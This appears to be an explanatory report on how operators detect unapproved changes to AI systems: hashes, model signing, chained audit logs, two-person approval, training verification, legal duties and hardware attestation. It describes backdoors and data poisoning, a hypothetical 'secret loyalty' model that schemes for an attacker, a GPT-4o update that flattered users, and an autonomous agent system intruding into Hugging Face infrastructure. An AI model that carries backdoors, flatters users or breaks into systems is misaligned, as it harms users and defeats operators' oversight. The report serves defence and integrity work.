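# Can Operators Detect That an AI System Has Been Altered Without Their Approval?

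## What counts as an unapproved change, and who is placed to notice it

An AI system in use consists of files, settings and stored text, and any of these can change after the people responsible have approved them. The cause may be a fault, an employee, an intruder, tampered training data or another AI system. The operator needs to know how reliably it can detect such changes. The operator may be the system's developer, an organisation that runs a copy of it, or a customer who builds on a remote service.

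An operator can easily detect a change to a recorded file by keeping a hash of it (a short value computed from its contents) and later computing the value again to see whether it differs. Harmful behaviour that a model acquired through an approved process is harder to detect. If someone slips bad examples into the training data, and the developer then trains, tests and releases the model in the usual way, any resulting harmful behaviour is part of the approved baseline, which is the recorded version of the whole system that the operator authorised. Every file matches that baseline, so comparing records will not reveal the behaviour. The operator has to find it directly, often without knowing what to look for.

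### The layers of a system

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they largely determine how it behaves, but they are only one part of what a user interacts with. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what AI providers disclose about changes after release, separates changes to the model from changes to the system around it (prompts, filters, routing, tools) and from differences between surfaces, such as a chatbot and the programming interface to the same model. It notes that current governance rules focus on the model, though many changes happen elsewhere.

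The earliest changes are to training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The weights behind a model name change whenever the provider moves that name to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

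Serving code runs the model's arithmetic at a chosen numerical precision. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a serving misconfiguration on one type of chip that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Precision varies between companies that host the same model. Together AI publishes the numerical format it uses to serve OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

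The system prompt holds standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that capped the length of replies, and code quality fell, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The harness is the software around a model that manages its context, tools, memory and settings. In March 2026, Anthropic changed a setting in Claude Code's harness, lowering the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten delays.

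Tools are programs a model can call. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a third-party image-generation add-on with hidden code that copies the user's login key to a remote server. Memory is text that a system keeps between sessions. A stored note, such as one that the user likes short answers, will shape later conversations whether or not it is true.

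A baseline that covers only the weights would miss most of this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) advises operators to record hashes or signed versions of the base model, its adapters (small sets of added weights), the tokenizer that cuts text into units, prompt templates, harness, plugins, skills, tool definitions, policy and an approved snapshot of memory. Anthropic's 2025 faults are a reason to add the serving code, the compiler and the numerical precision. Even that longer list has limits. In one of those faults, an older workaround had hidden a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions. The bug surfaced when engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem, so comparing compiler versions would not have revealed the cause.

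### Whether it changed, what changed, and whether it matters

An operator who suspects an unapproved change may want to know whether anything changed, what changed, or whether the change affects anyone. A method that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the question of whether a model has changed as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is θ₀ = θ₁, where θ₀ is the model's weights when monitoring starts and θ₁ is its weights at a later check. The alternative is θ₀ ≠ θ₁, and a tester who sees only outputs has to choose between the two. Rejecting the null hypothesis does not identify the cause. The possible changes the paper lists include further training, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and a new system prompt. A new prompt does not change the weights, but an outsider sees altered outputs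 whether the prompt or the weights changed.

Outsiders who suspect a change may not get an explanation from the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly queries to 189 endpoints (the network addresses at which providers serve models) over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

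Anthropic had the opposite problem with the length limit in Claude Code. Its engineers knew that the prompt had changed and could read the new line, but they misjudged whether it mattered. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, so they released the change on 16 April. After users complained, the engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model, and they removed the line on 20 April.

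### Approved changes with unapproved effects

An unapproved change is a departure from the baseline. An approved change can also have an effect that nobody approved, and a check for tampering will not detect it because the system still matches the baseline. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is an example. It combined a new training signal with several other adjustments. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they produced a model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and the company released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

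Whether a change is unapproved also depends on whose approval counts. A provider that updates a model has approved the update. The customer whose product runs on that model is also an operator, but has not approved the update and may never hear of it. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. For the customer, a silent update is an unapproved change, even though the provider considers it routine maintenance.

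### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Security specialists class these as integrity problems, as distinct from problems of confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping a service running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden behaviour planted in AI models, defines integrity as keeping AI systems free of "secret or unauthorized modifications" that might compromise their outputs or behaviour. The definition covers changes that could do harm, even if they haven't yet. It excludes most of what happened to GPT-4o, because OpenAI authorised each step.

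Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. Its mildest form is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can uncover by asking many questions on sensitive topics. A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The most serious form is a "sophisticated secret loyalty", where the model schemes for the attacker in all sorts of situations without needing a trigger. They thought that models at the time were not capable of this but might be in the near future.

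They seem too confident that sabotage is relatively straightforward to detect with benchmarks. Banerjee, in a shorter essay on the same subject, concedes that an attack can hurt real-world performance without lowering benchmark scores. Anthropic's unintended faults in 2025 degraded answers for weeks without the company's evaluations registering the problem, and a patient saboteur could presumably escape detection too. Banerjee sees a trade-off for attackers who use backdoors. A trigger that occurs in many settings does more damage than an obscure phrase, but testers are more likely to stumble on it.

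The source of a change affects where evidence of it will lie:

- A fault leaves no culprit and often no single symptom, though engineers can usually find it in the code or settings once they look.
- An insider has legitimate access. The insider may alter a system prompt, as in the unauthorised change to xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, or the private data used in the later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A hostile change with such a person's signature on it would look approved.
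- An intruder may swap the approved weights for a poisoned set trained elsewhere. This sidesteps every precaution taken with the training data, but a check of the weights' hash would expose it.
- Poisoned data can arrive from the public internet, with no break-in at all, and goes through the developer's own approved training process. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoning as the main route of attack, whether it reaches the public data or the private data used later in training. They give direct tampering with the weights a lower priority because it is easier to detect: it leaves visible traces, such as weights set to zero or a sudden rise in the model's error.
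- An AI agent may act as an intruder or, if a company uses it to build models, as an insider. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed an intrusion into part of the production infrastructure of that company, which hosts AI models and datasets, to an autonomous agent system. OpenAI (2026) linked the intrusion to its own models. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

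Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and also include terrorist groups. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from theft or ransom.

### What three operators can see

| Operator | Training data and records | Weights | Serving code, system prompt, harness | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation running a downloaded copy | Only what the developer publishes | Yes | Yes, its own | Yes |
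| Customer of a remote service | Only what the developer publishes | No | Only the parts the customer supplies | Yes, sometimes with probabilities |

Developers routinely save checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment, and record the model's error at each, so they have what they need to make a comparison. Banerjee remarks that they don't necessarily look at this information, and he would not be surprised if companies in a hurry skip the check. Even full access to a system doesn't guarantee that its developer will notice a problem quickly. The first of Anthropic's 2025 faults began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Users complained within days, but their reports looked like the usual complaints, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The model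 often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept test scores up, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

An organisation that runs a downloaded copy can hash the weights, and it controls the software that runs them. But it did not see how the model was trained, and if the model came with a backdoor, that backdoor is part of what the organisation approved.

The customer of a remote service can check much less. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one its safety evaluations describe. All nine offer versioned names, but the name returned with a response is the provider's own assertion. Six also have terms of service that forbid independent benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it. The scoring relied on public documents, so these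 figures describe what outsiders can check and don't cover the companies' internal controls. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence.

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download does not protect a customer who rents the model from a host against unapproved changes. Of the 37 suspected changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 34 affected open-weight models.

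Customers can notice a problem before the developer is able to confirm it. During the Claude Code troubles of 2026, some customers told Anthropic for weeks that something was wrong, and Fortune (2026) reported that they felt "gaslit" by its replies. Only Anthropic had the means to locate the problems, but it could not at first reproduce them in its own tests. It later credited users' reports with enabling it to find them.

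### False alarms, misses and the meaning of "reliably"

A test for change can produce a false alarm, by reporting a change that did not occur, or a miss, by failing to report one that did. Changes are rare compared with checks, so even at a low rate, false alarms can far outnumber real detections.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in about four months, or roughly one per 600 days of monitoring a single endpoint. At that rate, about 16 of every 10,000 daily checks would follow a change. Suppose a test catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the checks where nothing happened. It would catch about 14 of the 16 changes and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be genuine.

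The operator could repeat the test the next day and act only on two alarms in a row. If the errors on the two days are independent, false alarms fall to about one and the test still catches 13 of the 16 changes, though a day later. That assumption is optimistic, because a lasting quirk of the service could affect both runs. Hourly checks with the same 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,400 false alarms over the same period. Most alarms caused by real changes will also be a nuisance to an operator looking for tampering, because providers make routine changes far more often than anyone attacks them.

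A claim that operators can detect changes "reliably" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of change, the tester's access, both error rates and the time allowed. A method that finds retrained weights may miss a line added to a prompt, and a customer who sees only text cannot use a method that needs the weights. Time is the easiest condition to forget. OpenAI recognised the problem with its flattering model about two days after the rollout, and Anthropic took about a month to fix its routing fault. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined case in which foreign operatives poison a coding model and the developer finds out nine months later. By then the model has written nearly all new code at major companies, and nobody can tell which of that code is safe.

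## Fingerprints, signatures and audit logs of model versions

To find out later whether a model has changed, an operator has to record its state at the time of approval. Software companies have long done this for ordinary programs with hashes, digital signatures and version registries, and the same tools work on model weights. Comparing a stored file with its record almost always gives the right answer. However, someone who controls the records may be able to falsify them, and the records can't reveal changes made before they were created.

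### From checkpoint to deployment

After a developer settles on a checkpoint, a program reads every byte of the files and computes a hash. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and the same file always gives the same value. There are about 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the hash of a given first one. The operator can therefore treat two files as identical if their hashes match, and can be certain they differ if the hashes do not.

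Large models span many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the signing program lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.

An intruder who can replace a model's weights can often replace the manifest stored beside them, so the developer signs the manifest. Signing uses a pair of keys, one that the developer keeps private and one that it publishes. A program computes a signature from the manifest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. An intruder who swaps the weights therefore also has to steal the private key to sign a matching manifest.

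The developer then enters the version in a registry, with its manifest, its signature and its approval status. The approval status matters because old versions remain validly signed. If someone put back last year's model, with a flaw the developer has since fixed, its signature would still pass. An operator could detect the substitution only by checking a registry that shows which version is currently approved.

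At deployment, the serving machine recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. It also has to confirm that the expected signer made the signature and that the registry lists this version as approved. If any check fails, it should refuse to load the model. It should finish these checks before opening the files, since some model formats can run code as they load. *Sign Your Weights*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, reports that the security company JFrog found more than a hundred such models on Hugging Face in early 2024.

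A check at deployment does not detect later changes. *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a company founder, recommends repeating the check after any suspected incident. Banerjee and Aarne want operators to compare served models with reference hashes periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, because someone could alter the weights in memory after the files pass the check.

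### One altered weight

SHA-256 is too laborious to work by hand, but a toy hash shows what happens when a single weight changes. The toy hash multiplies the first weight in a file by 31, adds the next weight, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. It then repeats these steps with that remainder and the next weight, until the file ends. Suppose a model has nine weights, split across three files, and file 2 holds 5, 23 and 18. The first step gives 5 × 31 + 23 = 178. The second gives 178 × 31 + 18 = 5,536, which leaves a remainder of 551 after division by 997, so the hash of file 2 is 551. Applying the same rule to the three file hashes, in order, gives a combined hash for the model.

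| File | Approved weights | Hash | Weights found later | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 7, 40 | 822 | 12, 7, 40 | 822 |
| 2 | 5, 23, 18 | 551 | 5, 24, 18 | 582 |
| 3 | 30, 2, 9 | 985 | 30, 2, 9 | 985 |
| Combined | | 438 | | 402 |

Someone has raised the middle weight of file 2 from 23 to 24. An operator who kept only the combined hash would learn that the model had changed. One who kept all the file hashes could also trace the change to file 2, but could not tell from the file's two hashes, 551 and 582, which weight had changed or by how much. The operator would need to compare the file with an approved copy, number by number, to find that out. Even then, the operator could not tell from the comparison alone whether the model now behaves differently.

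An attacker could defeat the toy hash by lowering the last weight in file 2 by 31, from 18 to −13, which brings the file's hash back to 551. SHA-256 mixes its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to find such a compensating edit.

Hashing even a large model takes little time. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte a second, a single processor core would hash it in 140 seconds. If the model were split into 30 equal files, 30 cores working in parallel would hash them all in under five seconds.

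### Who signs models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has produced the most widely backed tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first full version on 4 April, and a formal specification of the signature format followed in June. One signature covers the whole manifest, which can include configuration files, the tokenizer and datasets as well as weights (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). The signature sits in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

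Companies can sign models with their own keys or certificates, or through Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default. With Sigstore, the training job proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore keeps the certificate and the signature in a transparency log, a record of signing events that others can inspect, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

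This arrangement leaves no long-lived key for a thief to take. A rogue insider with access to the right account can still obtain a certificate and sign a model as if the company had approved it. The log is supposed to prevent this, but it only makes the signature visible. That helps if someone at the company reads the log and recognises an entry that should not be there.

NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue and publishes each signature beside the model. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF standard, says NGC and Google's model repository Kaggle are both adopting the standard. However, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about where a model came from or how it has been modified. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models.

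According to the same article, companies rarely keep records of how they alter models after downloading them. This is a serious gap because a model that has been legitimately fine-tuned or compressed no longer matches the publisher's hash or signature. Unless the company signs its own version, it has nothing to check the file in service against.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, proposes signing models as the basis of trust between those who make them and those who use them (CoSAI, 2025). It describes three levels, the first of which is a plain signature. The second links each signed model to the models it came from, so a compressed copy would point back to the fine-tuned version and from there to the original. At the third, software automatically checks signed statements about a model against an organisation's policies.

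Where no such chain exists, an operator can try to reconstruct a model's ancestry from the model itself. Cisco's toolkit compares the architecture, the tokenizer and several statistical features of the weights to assess whether two models share an origin. It uses features chosen to survive fine-tuning, which helps operators trace an undocumented model. But the toolkit can't show that nobody has tampered with a model, because a maliciously fine-tuned version would also look like a close relative.

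Companies can also lose track of models within their own systems. The tianpan.co post describes teams that use a script to copy outside models into an internal store without verifying them, and stores that every data scientist can overwrite. The post is one engineer's account and gives no figures.

Little is publicly known about how the largest closed developers check the models they serve. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular hash checks and consider the whole field of AI infrastructure security badly underdeveloped. Officials have focused mostly on secrecy. RAND (2024), an influential report on securing model weights, covers only theft and copying and excludes integrity from its scope.

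### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by using signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published. The stated reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

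The order makes sense because someone may have modified a model before a company downloads it, and fine-tuning or compression can weaken a model's safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. Two experiments in the same article show how little a tester might notice. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran inside a programming agent and encountered its trigger, it leaked project credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

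A hash comparison with the developer's original would expose either change immediately. It detects even the smallest alteration, whereas a behavioural test works only if it happens to include the trigger.

The guidance is less strict about unsigned models. Companies should record the integrity of these models as an open risk, but may still use them. A ban would probably rule out much of what the open repositories offer, but recording the risk does not reduce it. The guidance also recommends monitoring the repositories that distribute a model for changes, and keeping filters and human oversight in place after deployment.

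Provenance establishes where a file came from, but not whether its developer made it well. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a follow-up set of tools released that December. It combines the two companies' list of risks with evaluations and further training to reduce those risks, so it addresses how a model behaves.

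### Prompts, settings and harness code

If operators sign a model's weights but don't record the rest of the system, they can wrongly believe that nothing has changed. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt would not have altered the hash of the weights, and neither would the lower reasoning setting in its harness.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. A check of the weights alone would find them identical to the approved version, and someone who read only the prompt might notice just an odd phrase.

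Hashing these parts takes almost no compute, since a prompt is a few thousand bytes long. Text is also easier to check than weights, because a person can read the old and new versions side by side and see what changed. The TechRadar piece recommends that operators record prompt templates, safety layers and sources of retrieved documents along with every fine-tune.

Much of this material is hard to fingerprint because it changes. Many systems build a new prompt for each request, adding the date, the user's details or retrieved text, so the hash of the final prompt is different every time. The operator can sign the template and the code that fills it in, and log the hash of each completed prompt for later investigation. Memory changes through ordinary use. An approved snapshot gives investigators a starting point, but a mismatch a week later is normal. A tool that runs on another company's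 server may change without altering any file the operator holds.

File signatures don't help customers of a remote service, because those customers never receive the files. Sharif, in a proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, observes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular version of a model. The proposal would add such signatures and link them to the training data. It is an individual's draft and has no standing as a standard. Even if providers adopted it, customers would have to trust them to sign honestly, since a provider could substitute a cheaper model and label its output with the usual version's name.

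### What an audit log has to hold

A registry shows which version is approved now, but investigators need a log of every change to find out how it got there. A useful entry records the person or program that made the change, the account used, the time, and the old and new hashes of whatever changed. It also records who approved the change and which tests they relied on, with the results. Banerjee and Aarne also include the model's intended behaviour, which gives later investigators a standard for judging whether an effect was unwanted.

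For Anthropic's length limit, the log entry would contain the hashes of the prompt with and without the new line, the release date of 16 April, and the internal tests that found no loss of quality. An engineer investigating complaints a few days later could list every change made shortly before the complaints began and reverse them one at a time. An unapproved change would show up as a new hash in use with no matching log entry.

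All this assumes that nobody has tampered with the log. Engineers protect it by chaining the entries. Each entry carries a hash computed from its own contents together with the hash of the entry before it:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the text of entry n, H is the hash function and cₙ is the chain value. Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone edits entry 40. The values from c₄₀ to c₁₀₀ no longer match the log, and the intruder has to recompute all 61 of them to hide the edit.

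An administrator who controls the log can do that in a fraction of a second, and the rewritten chain will be consistent. Chaining exposes an edit only to someone who holds a chain value saved before the edit, where the editor cannot alter it. An auditor who kept the original 32-byte c₁₀₀ would see that the new one differs. The operator therefore has to send chain values regularly to another organisation or write them to storage that cannot be overwritten. If it does this every hour, a dishonest administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

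Outside copies of the chain's hashes also expose deletion. If someone removes the last ten entries, the shorter chain still looks valid, but it conflicts with any hash an auditor holds from the removed entries. Protecting the chain does not help detect events that were never logged. The administrator may also control the program that compares hashes and could alter it to always report a match, so the comparison should run on a machine outside that administrator's control.

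Public transparency logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree, so users can check one entry without reading the whole log. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below it. A user can confirm that a signature is among a million entries with about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

### A second approver

Logs record what one person did. Requiring two people to approve a change means that one dishonest employee or stolen password is no longer enough to make one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for deploying a model and for modifying training data. They also recommend independent verification that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint.

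Suppose an attacker controls 1% of staff accounts. If a change needs one approval, there is a 1% chance that the request goes to a compromised account. If it needs two approvers, chosen independently, the chance that the attacker controls both is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Real accounts are less independent, because one phishing campaign may compromise a whole team. An administrator who can reset passwords, or an executive who can order a colleague to approve, can also effectively provide both approvals.

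Software has to enforce the rule by refusing to load anything without both signatures. A rule that relies on staff to follow it can fail, as xAI's did in 2025 when someone bypassed its review to change Grok's prompt. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* lists a software-enforced check of this general kind that the company uses, Binary Authorization for Borg, which blocks unreviewed software from its internal computing clusters.

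A second person's signature gives more assurance for a prompt than for a set of weights, though the two look the same in the log. A reviewer can read a new line in a prompt and object to it, but can't read 70 billion weights to judge whether the model contains a backdoor. A reviewer of weights can recompute the hash on a separate machine and confirm that the file is the one the testers used, which would stop someone from testing one model and releasing another.

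Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them. A company that changes its prompts several times a day will feel the delay more than one that releases a model every few months. Extra approvals also don't guarantee better judgement, as OpenAI showed when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### Valid signatures on bad models

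A signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for a file, but it is just as valid if the file was already compromised. ProjectDiscovery could have signed its altered copy of Alibaba's model with its own key, and any check against that key would have succeeded. A careful user would catch this by insisting on Alibaba's signature. But if an intruder had poisoned the model inside Alibaba before anyone signed it, Alibaba would have signed the backdoored model with its real key, and the check would have succeeded for every customer who followed the guidance on provenance.

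A clean record can delay the discovery of this kind of compromise, because investigators tend to rule out whatever has passed a check. A hash check will also raise a false alarm if an engineer re-saves a model in another file format, because the hash changes even though the weights do not.

A stolen key is harder to detect. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE in which weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the developer set. The machine signs its proof with a key held in hardware. According to the article, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised key or from one that an attacker has extracted from the chip. The same is true of a developer's signing key. Checking the signature will not reveal the theft, so the developer has to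 learn of it another way, such as by finding a transparency log entry for a signature that nobody at the company made.

Once the developer knows a signing key has been stolen, it can revoke the key, but it must also decide which earlier signatures to trust. If the log records reliable times, signatures logged before the theft can still be trusted. A thief who backdates a new signature cannot insert it into the earlier part of the log without breaking the chain that links the entries. Short-lived certificates reduce the problem by removing the permanent key, but attackers can then target the account that requests certificates, or the training job itself.

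Other failures can occur while all the signatures and keys are valid. During Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, hashes of the weights on each server would presumably have matched those of the intended files. The fault was in how requests were assigned to servers, so only a record of the routing rules could have pointed to it.

### Models in training

Hashing can verify a file only if the file should stay the same, but training changes a model's weights at every step, often hundreds of thousands of times in a run. Banerjee and Aarne note that this leaves no stable reference hash to compare with. A developer can detect whether a checkpoint was swapped in storage by hashing it when the system saves it and again when training resumes from it. Between checkpoints, the developer expects the weights to change, so a hash cannot distinguish a legitimate update from a malicious one.

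One response is to record everything. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full record of a step might contain the weights before and after the update, the gradients (the corrections computed from that step's data), the state of the optimizer that applies them, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect storage to be a major bottleneck, and a rough calculation supports this. For a model of 70 billion weights, the weights and gradients take about 140 gigabytes each at two bytes per number. A common optimizer keeps two more numbers per weight at four bytes each, which adds 560 gigabytes. The total is 840 gigabytes a step, or 420 petabytes over 500,000 steps, excluding training data. Saving a full record only once every thousand steps would cut this to 420 terabytes, which a large developer could manage.

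Storing just a 32-byte hash for each of 500,000 training steps would take only 16 megabytes. The list would prevent anyone from later replacing a saved checkpoint without being detected. It would not show whether the steps were legitimate, because nobody can recover the weights from a hash.

To check the steps, an auditor must rerun some of them from the recorded data and see whether the same weights result. At present the weights often differ, even when everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the answer. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training spreads such sums over thousands of processors that may finish in a different order each time, so two honest runs of the same training procedure can end with different weights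 and entirely different hashes. Banerjee and Aarne see promise in training methods that give exactly the same result every time, but say they need more research.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they hold. The developer would keep enough information to show an inspector that the training run it declared had produced those snapshots. Shavit wanted to enforce rules on large training runs, but the same evidence could help a developer check its own runs. In an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, an auditor repeats selected training steps and accepts small differences due to rounding. Other researchers later found ways to produce false proofs that passed, which is a risk with any check that tolerates small errors.

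Random sampling can miss tampering that is confined to a few segments. Suppose a run has 500 saved segments and the auditor repeats 25 of them at random, which takes about 5% of the original computation and would still be expensive for a frontier model. If an intruder tampered with 50 segments, the auditor has about a 93% chance of repeating at least one of them, but the chance falls to 5% if the intruder tampered with only one.

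An auditor who repeated every training step would still miss poisoned data that the developer had recorded accurately. The same bad examples would produce the same weights, so the auditor would confirm that the run went as documented. If someone later identified the bad examples, the record would show which models had trained on them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system might present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not yet apply, because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act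 lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The logging rules do not require anyone to compare a running system with an approved hash. A separate article on cybersecurity comes closer to a duty to detect. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The Act sets no error rate or deadline for detecting such an attack.

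California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents and how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. Developers can choose their methods, so one could comply without signing its checkpoints or chaining its logs.

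The law's reporting duty is narrower, because an unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that finds altered weights before anyone is hurt therefore has no duty to report them under that provision. When there is an incident, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the deadline never starts if nobody discovers the change. The developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

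## Checking that the running system is the approved one

A model's file can match the hash the operator recorded even when the running system differs from the approved one. When a server starts, a program reads the weights from storage, sometimes converts them to another numerical format, and copies them into the memory of one or more GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Serving code then assembles each prompt, runs the model and chooses the words of the reply. Any of these steps can depart from what the operator approved. A server may load an old file by mistake, or an intruder may edit the weights once they are in memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider can also save money by secretly running a smaller or compressed model, or may send requests to another version when the advertised one is busy.

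Operators can check a running system by attestation, in which the hardware reports what it has loaded, or by recomputation, in which a trusted machine regenerates a sample of the answers.

### Weights altered in memory

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could remotely alter a model's weights in a server's memory. According to a CNN story carried by Scripps News, one altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said users would not notice it.

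The attacker first needs network access to one of two auxiliary processors: a data processing unit, which helps run the data centre, or a baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage a server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. NVIDIA, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the "hypothetical scenarios" contained nothing the industry did not already know, and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium answered that such protections depend on how operators configure them. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible.

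The demonstration doesn't establish how many data centres meet these conditions, but access to a management controller may not be hard to get. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and built nine working exploits.

Weights in memory can also change to wrong values that nobody chose. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes experiments on workstation GPUs in which error-correcting memory corrected two induced errors to the wrong value and left no trace.

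### Attestation, step by step

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected zone in a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. NVIDIA offers one on its recent data-centre GPUs. A typical check runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it. The hardware combines the hashes into a single value, as in a chained log.
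3. The weights usually arrive after start-up, so the loading program has to hash them and add the result to the measurement.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the approved value.

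If the values differ, the verifier can withhold the key to the encrypted weights, as in OPAQUE's scheme. Corvex (2026) says in a press release that its similar product does the same. A customer of a remote service also needs evidence that the answers come from the machine that passed the check. The server can provide this by creating a connection key inside the protected zone and including the public half in the signed report.

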